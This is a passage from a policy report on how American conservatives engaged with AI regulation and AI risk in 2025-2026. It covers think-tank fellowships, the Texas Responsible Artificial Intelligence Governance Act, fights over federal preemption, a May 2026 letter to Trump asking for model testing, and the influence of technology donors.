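| Right on Crime's Statement of Principles | TPPF, a conservative state think tank | Well-known conservatives | A public signature under conservative principles |
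| FAI's two fellowships | FAI, a center-right technology think tank | Conservative policy professionals, by application | Eight weeks of sessions, a retreat and a short memo |
| FAI's research stream at MATS | MATS, with an FAI mentor | Researchers of any politics | A research project |
| R Street's fellowship | R Street, a free-market think tank | House and Senate policy staff of either party | Six evening sessions |
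| Horizon and FAI's workshop | Horizon and FAI | Anyone interested in federal AI policy | Three days |

Right on Crime asked people with established reputations to take a public position, whereas the AI programs ask lesser-known people to learn about a subject, and none requires them to endorse a view. FAI publishes its fellows' names, but being listed means only that a person took a course. The fellows give up more time than Right on Crime's signatories had to, but they risk their reputations less.

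R Street's evenings and the leadership network's dinners are more like Nolan's off-the-record lunches than Right on Crime's 2010 launch. People can ask a naive question or try out an unpopular argument without defending it publicly. But Nolan's guests ran conservative organizations and could change what those organizations told politicians. A legislative correspondent in Hawley's office can't do that. Some of FAI's fellows may run such organizations in ten years.

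TPPF had built its reputation on other subjects before it took up prison policy, whereas FAI works mainly on technology and energy and is close to the industry its fellows may have to regulate. Sankar, the Palantir executive, speaks at FAI's events and to its fellows. Dean Ball, one of its best-known analysts, took a job at OpenAI in 2026 and stayed on at FAI as a non-resident fellow.

Those connections give fellows access to people who understand the technology, but they could also make conservatives who distrust large technology companies suspicious of the program. FAI can partly answer that suspicion by pointing to the critical study it published in 2025 of how 11 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, deal with China.

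### AE Studio's meetings with Republicans

AE Studio tried to persuade Republican policymakers directly during 2024. It met representatives of the House task force on AI, senior congressional aides and researchers at influential think tanks. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, its staff describe an approach that took shape over several months:

1. They explained the technical basics first, including how little anyone understands about what happens inside an AI model and why models improve as developers make them larger.
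2. They added examples of weak security at leading AI companies and of Chinese theft of trade secrets.
3. They gave people time to absorb this before proposing any policy.
4. The policymakers then began to suggest measures of their own, such as more money for the government's AI safety institute or a larger role for the Pentagon.

AE Studio's staff were at first reluctant to recommend their own company's unconventional research, but feedback persuaded them to be more direct.

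They also argued that conservatives, who want to preserve what earlier generations built, have reason to prevent a technology from destroying it. The staff invoked Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who insisted on planning for nuclear war when others found the subject unthinkable. They told Republicans that safety did not require slower progress, and that the United States could not win a race with China by building a system it could not control.

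The last argument depends on finding alignment methods that make AI systems more useful as well as safer. AE Studio's staff wanted such methods so that companies would adopt them willingly, and they expected a Republican government to reject any method that made American systems much less capable. If the best safety measures turn out to make systems less useful, a lawmaker who accepted the argument in this form would have no reason to support them.

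The order of the steps is the most useful part of the account, and it resembles Nolan's habit of starting with small favors. But Nolan was asking old friends, while AE Studio's staff called themselves "fairly new to the policy space". They do not name any of the policymakers they met or report that anyone took a job in AI policy because of the meetings.

### Miller's speech and the objection to it

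Geoffrey Miller took a harsher message to a larger audience at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025, where he spoke in a session called "AI and the American Soul". JD Vance had become prominent partly through speeches at earlier conferences, and this one drew many Trump administration staff members whom a recruiter would want to meet.

Miller had followed AI since working on neural networks as a graduate student 35 years earlier, but he introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. He then applied his listeners' beliefs to artificial superintelligence, which he defined much more demandingly than Hammond, as a system vastly smarter than all humans who have ever lived. Miller compared the spread of such systems to mass immigration, saying they would take Americans' jobs without sharing their faith or traditions. He said they would replace husbands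 as breadwinners and leave every family dependent on government payments. He also predicted that children would learn their values from AI tutors that Bay Area companies would fill with leftist and secular ideas.

He asked all countries to stop developing superintelligence. When critics objected that China would then build it first, he replied that the two countries were racing toward a cliff, not a prize, and that once both governments understood this, neither would have a reason to cheat on a ban. This is the weakest step in his argument, since a government might doubt the danger, or think it could stop just short of it with a large military advantage.

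Miller, who wanted to ban superintelligence, judged the speech "pretty successful". He reported good questions from the audience, interest from conservative media and an interview with Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's program *War Room*. Hammond, whose institute opposed a pause, appeared on the same program later that year to discuss competition with China.

Kaj Sotala objected that Miller's attack on Rationalists would turn his listeners against possible allies. Miller replied that much technical safety work was "safety-washing", which lets companies appear careful while they keep building. He thought many Rationalists and effective altruists were naive and that the industry was exploiting them.

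Who is right in this dispute depends partly on what the speech was for. If the aim was to stigmatize AI developers, as Miller said, safety researchers at AI companies are a reasonable target. The speech is less suitable for recruiting. A young Senate aide whom Miller persuaded would find Rationalists at MATS and, among FAI's speakers, an executive of an AI software company. Miller did not suggest anywhere else to train or apply for work.

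AE Studio and Miller also show that "the conservative case" on AI can support incompatible advice. Both appealed to the wish to preserve what conservatives value, but AE Studio told Republicans that they could have safety and faster progress together, while Miller told them to treat the industry as an enemy.

### Attendance and career changes

At least 58 people had taken FAI's fellowship by the end of July 2026, counting the 38 on its list and the 20 in the third cohort. It is unknown how many changed careers because of it, since FAI gives one job title for each fellow and does not say whether they held that job before the course. FAI recruits people who already work in policy, so many of the congressional aides on the list probably had that job when they applied.

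The Foundation for American Innovation's strongest claim is that two members of the first cohort took AI jobs at the White House. Graves reported this in the foundation's *Quarterly Update Q3 2025* (2025) but did not name the two. None of the 18 people listed from that cohort has a White House title, and the only fellow listed in the Executive Office of the President, a senior counselor, belonged to the second cohort. The list could be outdated or incomplete, so the claim may still be true. But people ready for a White House job might have been hired without a six-week course.

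The progress of Emerson Alden, a fellow in the second cohort, is easier to follow. FAI lists Alden as one of its research interns. By the summer of 2026, Drayson's *Updates from the AI Team* described Alden as an FAI research fellow and co-author of a paper on industrial robots. This is a step into policy work, but it happened inside the organization that ran the course, and Alden may already have been an intern there.

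Of the 42 people who attended the workshop with Horizon in 2025, nearly 90 percent said they were more excited about a policy career afterwards. Horizon reports that some now work at, or are affiliated with, the White House science office, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Heritage and other institutions. One participant doubted that they would have moved into policy without a Horizon workshop. However, the attendees had applied because they were already considering a policy career, and Horizon does not say how many of the 42 found new jobs or how many were conservative.

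Whether people change jobs is also too narrow a test for a part-time course. FAI designed its fellowship so that people could keep their jobs, and a legislative director who learns enough to spot a loophole in an AI bill is more useful in the same post. R Street's course has the same purpose. That benefit would show up in the bills and memos the fellows worked on, but neither organization appears to have published a follow-up on that work.

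## Support and opposition on the right to AI rules, 2025 to 2026

Right on Crime could tell Republican legislators that Texas had already done what it recommended. Conservatives who want rules for AI can similarly point to the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which TPPF also supported and which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law restricts some uses of AI by government and business, but it has very little to do with AI risk.

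### From the first draft to the final act

Giovanni Capriglione, a state representative, wrote the act after he and Senator Tan Parker, both Republicans, met with experts on AI, technology and consumer advocacy. His first version, House Bill 1709, regulated AI in health care, employment and finance and followed the European Union's AI Act, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025).

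While the bill was still a draft, more than 20 free-market groups wrote to Texas lawmakers that it would impose heavy costs and make the state unwelcoming to open-source projects. They compared the draft to laws in California and Colorado. Their letter appears in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*. Grover Norquist, who had hosted Right on Crime's launch at Americans for Tax Reform, was one of the signers. He told Texas to copy Utah's "light-touch" rules instead, and said Utah often did a better job of living up to its conservative reputation.

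House Bill 1709 never reached a committee. Capriglione came back with a much milder bill, House Bill 149, which passed the House 146 to 3 and the Senate 31 to 0. The House accepted the Senate's amendments 121 to 17. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, still objected in its testimony that the bill did not define "intent" clearly, and Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* recounts that group's advice to vote no.

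The final act has these main provisions:

- Government agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. They may not use AI to give people "social scores", or to identify them from biometric data without consent where that would violate their rights.
- Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime.
- Nobody may build a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the sole intent of violating constitutional rights or producing child pornography.
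- Only the attorney general can sue, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation first. Penalties run from $10,000 for a violation that a company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing one.
- Companies can test AI systems for up to three years in a "sandbox", a program that exempts them from some state rules.
- A council of seven appointees advises the legislature but cannot issue binding rules.

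### What TPPF did

David Dunmoyer, who directs the Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF)'s technology campaign, Better Tech for Tomorrow, was the most visible supporter of House Bill 149 outside the legislature. He testified for the bill in the Senate (*TPPF's David Dunmoyer Testifies in Support of HB 149*), and The Dallas Express quoted him as being "in strong support". An earlier TPPF paper had called for "light-touch, values-driven, state-based" guardrails.

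TPPF claimed less credit for this act than Marc Levin had for the 2007 prison decision. In *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 out of the Texas House*, Dunmoyer attributed the bill to Capriglione and "hundreds of stakeholders". He also hoped it would become a national model, which is how TPPF had presented the 2007 reform.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF) explained its objections to stricter AI rules in *State AI policy preemption* (2025). Its main example was SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. TPPF complained that developers would have had to show there was "zero possibility" of hazardous capabilities. That overstates the final bill, which required them to take reasonable care. TPPF preferred the Texas approach of punishing harmful purposes over "onerous pre-deployment, testing,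 and licensing requirements."

Many people who work on AI risk want such testing before release. So although TPPF could be a respected host for conservatives interested in AI policy, it has publicly opposed one of the main policies AI risk advocates would want them to promote.

### Whether the act addresses AI risk

The act does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, publish safety plans or report accidents. Its ban on encouraging violence applies only to systems that intentionally aim to encourage harm, and a developer is not liable when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. A company that carelessly released a dangerous model, such as a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon, would probably not have violated the act.

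The law's terms fit loss of control even less, since developers don't intend for a system to escape their control. The attorney general also cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, even though a developer could lose control of a model while testing it.

Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, supported the bill and told The Texas Tribune that he liked its narrow focus on "real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios". He was less happy that ordinary Texans could not sue.

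A few of the act's provisions could indirectly help with AI risk. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask a company how it measures its system's performance, what limitations it knows of and what safeguards it uses. A company that finds a violation through adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can use that as a defense. This gives companies some reason to test their systems, but the violations in question are mostly intentional.

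### Whether it has results to show

The 2007 prison decision came with a forecast, a budget and a countable prison population, so legislators had numbers to compare, even if the Texas record was flawed. The AI act has no equivalent. It requires an annual report on how many companies join the sandbox and how their systems perform, which will measure business activity more than safety. The attorney general had until September 1, 2026, to open a website for complaints, but a rise in complaints could mean either that AI was causing more harm or that more people had heard of the website.

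The act also costs money rather than saving it. While the bill was before the Senate, the Texas Tribune reported an estimate that it would cost $25 million and require 20 new state employees. Agencies do not have to carry out their new duties unless the legislature funds them. In *Will Abbott and Paxton Enforce the Rules or Bow to Big Tech?*, Adrian Shelley of the consumer group Public Citizen questioned whether Texas's leaders would enforce the law against large technology companies.

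TPPF offered evidence that light regulation attracts business. Dunmoyer said more AI companies were moving to Texas than to any other state, but he said this before the act passed, so the act cannot have attracted them. Admirers of the prison reform had made a similar mistake when they credited it with a fall in crime that began in the 1990s, before the reform.

A better record on AI risk would require a law that addressed it and something to measure. Legislators could track how many developers published safety plans, how often outside testers found dangerous capabilities, and how quickly companies fixed them. These measures would show whether companies had changed what they did, though they wouldn't prove that a law had prevented a catastrophe.

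For now, the act is mainly useful as a political example. A Republican legislature regulated AI with almost no opposition in either chamber, and a conservative think tank praised it for doing so. Texas legislative leaders have told committees to study the regulation of AI under House Bill 149 before the 2027 session, according to Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Sets Its Sights On Data Centers And AI*.

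### The fight over preemption

While Texas was finishing its act, the U.S. House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Overriding state laws with a federal one is called preemption. Norquist supported the Senate's version, arguing in Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* that it would end "patchwork regulation" by the states. TPPF asked Congress to narrow the ban so it would stop California's approach but spare Texas's.

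The Republican Party of Texas went much further. Its resolution condemned any federal attempt to stop states from regulating AI and called the House provision a concession to the technology industry at the expense of privacy, safety and state sovereignty. It also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, on the danger that unchecked AI poses to humanity. The resolution was mainly about states' rights, but it shows that a state Republican Party was willing to endorse concern about AI risk.

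Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 149 on June 22, 2025, while the U.S. Senate was still debating the ban. In a statement filed with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he said he would tell state agencies to protect their federal funding if federal law prohibited enforcement. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that state leaders feared losing that funding. The Senate then removed the ban from the federal bill.

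President Trump revived the idea on December 11, 2025, with an executive order. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" laws. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, expected the order to face legal obstacles. Lawyers at King & Spalding thought the order's timing suggested that the Texas act was among its targets, although the act was much milder than the laws of California and Colorado.

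Texas legislators of both parties had already defended their law. In November 2025, state senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, and 15 colleagues asked the state's two U.S. senators to oppose any federal restriction. Eight of the 15 were Republicans and seven were Democrats. They argued that a ban would undo Texas's work on child pornography, privacy and discrimination, according to Route Fifty's *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump's order targeting state AI laws* (2025). (The senators did not mention that their own act overrides any city's rules on AI, which a mayor might have found ironic.)

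On the other side, representatives of 43 organizations asked Congress on January 28, 2026, to temporarily suspend certain state AI laws while it worked out a national framework. They argued in Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) that differing state rules raise prices and hurt small companies, which cannot afford as many lawyers as large ones. The signers included Norquist, several technology trade associations, and R Street, which teaches AI policy to congressional staff.

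Eleven of the 43 signers came from state or regional think tanks, including Michigan's Mackinac Center and North Carolina's John Locke Foundation. John Hood, the John Locke Foundation's president in 2010, was an early signatory of Right on Crime. Right on Crime had relied on think tanks like these to persuade state legislatures, which some of them were now asking Congress to overrule.

TPPF is not on the list. This is consistent with its earlier request to protect the Texas act, but does not prove that it opposed the letter.

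In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own framework, which would override state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI. Four days later, a coalition that included Independent Women (2026) praised it in a letter. Texas lawmakers had concerns about AI's expansion, according to Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmakers Respond to Trump's Proposed National AI Framework*.

Conservatives on both sides of this dispute can appeal to principle. Norquist's allies want free markets and a single national economy, while the Texas party wants the federal government to leave states alone. In 2010 the movement's leaders gave Republican legislators one answer about what conservatives could support on prisons, but legislators who look to the same kinds of leaders on AI will get at least two different answers.

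### The May 2026 letter to Trump

In mid-May 2026, the group Humans First sent Trump a letter from more than 60 of his allies, asking him to order the government to test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that most of the White House disagreed, believing America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light and overturning most state AI laws.

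The signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who chairs Humans First; and Brendan Steinhauser, who a year earlier had called on conservatives to lead on AI security. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, and Michael Toscano, an advocate for families. Around three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* also remarks on the number of church leaders.

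The signers were worried about AI in the military, nuclear weapons and the financial system, and about its effects on children and workers. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump* quotes them as saying that no private company should decide alone to release technology that could threaten national security. They also warned that companies might use dangerous systems internally without releasing them, which the Texas act does not address. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes their appeal to "America First" and their attack on "unelected elites" who experiment on the public.

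| | Statement of Principles, 2010 | Humans First letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Conservatives in general | President Trump |
| Request | Judge prisons by safety, results and cost | Order mandatory tests and government approval of powerful AI models |
| Main arguments | Limited government, personal responsibility, public safety, saving money | National security, protection of families and workers, distrust of technology companies |
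| Well-known signers | Gingrich, Meese, Norquist, Colson | Bannon, Kremer, Steinhauser |
| Largest group of signers | State think tanks, 14 of 35 by March 2011 | Church leaders, about three dozen of more than 60 |

A conservative could sign the Statement without endorsing any particular bill, but anyone who signed the letter was asking for a new federal power over private companies. A signature on the letter is therefore better evidence of what the signer believes. That demand also limited who could sign, since someone like Norquist could hardly have agreed to it.

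The signers' standing also differed. Gingrich and Meese had been known for decades as representatives of mainstream conservatism. Bannon's standing comes from his large audience and his loyalty to Trump. That may be more useful now that Trump has much of the authority Steven Teles once attributed to the movement's "cue-makers". But Bannon's signature is less likely to reassure a free-market Republican, or to help a young aide explain a new job to a future employer at a conservative think tank.

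The church leaders are perhaps the closest link to the history of prison reform, in which evangelicals were more important than libertarians. Before them, evangelical leaders had written to Trump about AI, telling him that he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence" and asking him to guide the technology. Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* found that, despite the flattery, they were asking for a different policy from his. However, Colson's volunteers had learned about prisons by visiting them for years, and signing a letter requires no such experience.

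### What the White House did

The administration was already moving toward some kind of review when the letter arrived. In early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. Officials were also drafting an executive order to formalize voluntary reviews. Lau and Frame (2026) report in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a briefing by Anthropic in April had made officials more worried about national security.

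Trump then postponed the order. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) attributed this to pressure from technology billionaires, less than a week after Axios reported on the letter.

On June 2 he signed an order after all, creating a voluntary review of certain models. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, was relieved in *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the review did not resemble the approval process for new drugs. The draft had also called for a voluntary review, so the billionaires seem only to have delayed the order, although they may have won changes in the details. Bannon and his fellow signers did not get the mandatory review they had wanted.

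The administration did not publish the framework for the reviews. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They thanked Trump for his efforts on AI before making their request, and they objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Protect Democracy, a group that opposes abuses of presidential power, went to court for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

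On September 29, Trump announced that he and a group of AI executives had signed an accord on internal and external reviews of the technology. He described it as a way for companies to "self-police", according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Outside reviewers could make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous result. But the accord still leaves many decisions to companies, which the signers of the May letter had objected to.

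By the fall of 2026, the federal government had an accord with the companies and a voluntary review whose terms it kept confidential. A conservative who wanted to work on AI risk could have helped decide which models need a review, what the tests should measure and what happens when a model fails, all questions the letter's signers had left open.

### Charges about left-wing money

Some conservatives believe that campaigns for AI rules in Republican states are a project of the left. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) makes the most detailed case, focusing on two nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which supported Republican bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The bills would require AI companies to publish safety plans, so they come closer to addressing AI risk than the Texas act.

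Encode's founder said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also gives heavily to Democrats. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors.

The Examiner also traced what the groups did in Nebraska and Utah. In Nebraska, they hired the same lobbying firm within days of each other and spent nearly $50,000 by mid-March. On January 15, soon after they had registered, a Republican introduced the bill they wanted. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Republican representative Doug Fiefia, who introduced a similar bill days later. Encode also paid for a poll there and used the results in text messages to voters.

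Encode's co-executive director replied that the group was nonpartisan and worked with policymakers in both parties. The Secure AI Project gave a similar answer and added that elected officials often approached it because the public wanted safeguards.

The Examiner's facts about lobbying come from public records and seem solid, but they do not show that the groups persuaded Republicans to adopt new views. A legislator who plans to introduce a bill in January may well talk to sympathetic groups in December, and those groups would then register to lobby. The gift to Fiefia looks worse because it came just before his bill, but donors also give to politicians who already agree with them.

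*The Dossier*, a conservative newsletter, made a harsher accusation against Humans First, the group behind the May letter. Its article *Astroturf and EA Dollars* describes Humans First as a fake grassroots movement built by effective altruists. According to the article, two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group, and the center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

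The $12 million went to the Center for AI Safety, and The Dossier identifies no grant from Coefficient Giving to Humans First. If the center's employees did found Humans First, its supporters might reasonably want to know that people from the AI safety field helped create it, but that would not show who funds it now. The Dossier also calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle" but quotes no proposal by the group to restrict speech, and the May letter was about testing models for danger.

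Even The Dossier accepts that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may be sincere. It says their views on AI came from their own conservative and biblical beliefs, and accuses the organizers of "harvesting" those views. Pat Nolan had done something similar when he looked for conservatives with doubts about prisons and gave them something to sign.

The clearest public record of such funding is for FAI, which neither article accuses. Open Philanthropy gave it two grants totaling nearly $1 million.

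Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, which studies how nonprofits use their money, wrote in 2021 that a conservative group does nothing wrong by taking liberal money or disagreeing with other conservatives, but that people should be skeptical of groups that move left as the money arrives. This is a fair test, and Nolan passes it easily because he had worked on prisons for years before the foundations supported him. Several AI groups are too new to have a record from before their funding, so their conservative staff will have to rely on their personal records.

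Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, offers another explanation for the attacks. In an essay on his website, he argues that Trump's advisers from the technology industry would start a fight within their party if they dismissed worries about jobs or children, because powerful Republicans share those worries. Attacking AI safety advocates is safer, he says, since there are "no effective altruists in the GOP". Leicht was trying to persuade the two sides to make a deal, and he exaggerates a little. But if he is right, AI safety's shortage of conservatives has made it easier to attack.

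### Voters and AI

By 2015, the prison reformers had three advantages. Voters had stopped worrying about crime, the reformers could present their cause as a limit on government, and no powerful Republican constituency opposed them.

AI differs on the first point because voters are becoming more worried about it. Growing fear of crime would have hurt prison reform, since frightened voters wanted harsher sentences. Voters worried about AI tend to want more rules, which makes it safer for a Republican to support them. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. Eighty-seven percent wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security, according to Fortune. The institute has an obvious interest in such results, and respondents can approve of safety tests without giving anything up. A question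 that asked voters to choose between testing and staying ahead of China would be more informative.

Politicians' actions are better evidence. In June 2026 Abbott called for new regulation of data centers, which AI requires. Martinez (2026), in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*, calls this striking for a Republican governor in such a business-friendly state. The leaders of both chambers of the Texas legislature have made data centers a priority for 2027.

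But these voters worry mostly about water, electricity, land, jobs and children. A Republican can respond to all of those concerns without mentioning biological weapons or loss of control. Public concern gives conservatives who work on AI risk a more attentive audience, but they will still have to persuade that audience that catastrophic risks deserve attention too.

Relying on worried voters is also risky. Right on Crime kept its influence longest on technical bills that few people followed, and it lost badly when a governor made crime a public issue. An AI disaster could bring quick support for strict rules, but hurried legislators might not ask whether the rules would work.

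### Arguments from limited government

Conservatives have connected AI to their distrust of government in several ways. The Texas act stops agencies from scoring citizens, and the Texas party defended the state's right to make its own laws. In his 2025 column for Townhall, Steinhauser warned that "Big Tech and Big Government" could work together to spy on Americans and silence dissent. Conservatives could also criticize Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers as a spending problem, since its annual cost has grown from $14 million to a projected $3 billion, according to Mondaq.

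These arguments support limiting what government does with AI or spends on it. The May letter supported letting an agency keep a private company's product off the market, which these arguments do not justify. The signers relied on national security, which many conservatives accept as a job for a strong government. Right on Crime had made a similar allowance when it called public safety a core responsibility of the state.

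National security may be enough to justify testing models that could help an enemy build weapons. It is a weaker argument for rules that would slow American companies, because opponents can reply that China will benefit. The safety plans in the Nebraska and Utah bills are easier to justify to conservatives because they require companies to disclose what they are doing, but do not have an official decide whether a product can go on sale.

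### Technology donors

Technology companies have far more money than the prosecutors and guards who opposed prison reform. Public Citizen, a frequent critic of the industry, counted at least $1.1 billion in campaign contributions and lobbying for Trump's benefit.

Some of the industry's money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, wants national rules and less regulation. It raised more than $50 million in the last months of 2025 from backers including a co-founder of OpenAI and a co-founder of Palantir. A rival nonprofit, Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards and control by the states, and has received $20 million from Anthropic. Committees affiliated with the two groups spent money on Texas candidates for Congress in the spring of 2026, according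 to a Texas Tribune tally.

| Candidate | Party | Affiliation of the committee | Spending |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Chris Gober | Republican | Leading the Future | $747,000 |
| Tom Sell | Republican | Leading the Future | $579,000 |
| Jessica Steinmann | Republican | Leading the Future | $511,000 |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Public First Action | $480,000 |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Public First Action | $234,000 |
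| Colin Allred | Democrat | Public First Action | $150,000 |
| Jace Yarbrough | Republican | Leading the Future | $130,000 |

By these figures, Leading the Future's committee accounted for about 70 percent of the $2.8 million. The Tribune puts the committee's share at more than three-quarters as of mid-March. Gober, Steinmann and Yarbrough won their nominations, and Sell reached a runoff with 40 percent of the vote.

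The advertisements mostly avoided AI. They called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and said Steinmann would promote American innovation. The committees apparently did not think support for the industry would win votes. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, said the committees were choosing candidates who already agreed with them, not trying to change anyone's mind. He added that new members of Congress have little control over which bills advance.

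Leicht thinks the industry's power over Republicans is weaker than it looks. Its allies in the administration offer expertise, business connections and money, but unlike the Christian right they do not bring a large bloc of voters. Those assets work well on subjects few people care about. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, frightened politicians easily because hardly any of them had strong views on cryptocurrency. They work less well on AI, because a politician who opposes technology companies can gain popularity by complaining that they are spending money against him.

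*The right's looming war over AI*, an opinion article in the Christian magazine WORLD, calls the gap between the Republican Party's technology wing and its social conservatives a "chasm". The split was visible one day in September 2025, when Josh Hawley told the National Conservatism conference that AI threatened "the common man's liberty" while Trump prepared to host technology executives at the White House a few blocks away.

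Technology donors are therefore a real obstacle, but so far they have succeeded only some of the time. They reportedly helped delay a federal order, and Capriglione dropped his stricter bill after the industry objected. But they did not get the ten-year ban on state laws through the Senate, and they could not stop a weaker act from passing in Texas. A Republican who proposes rules for the developers of the most powerful models should expect much stronger opposition than Jerry Madden faced over prisons. Unlike Madden, that Republican could also expect some help from within the industry, since at least one of those developers is funding supporters of AI rules.
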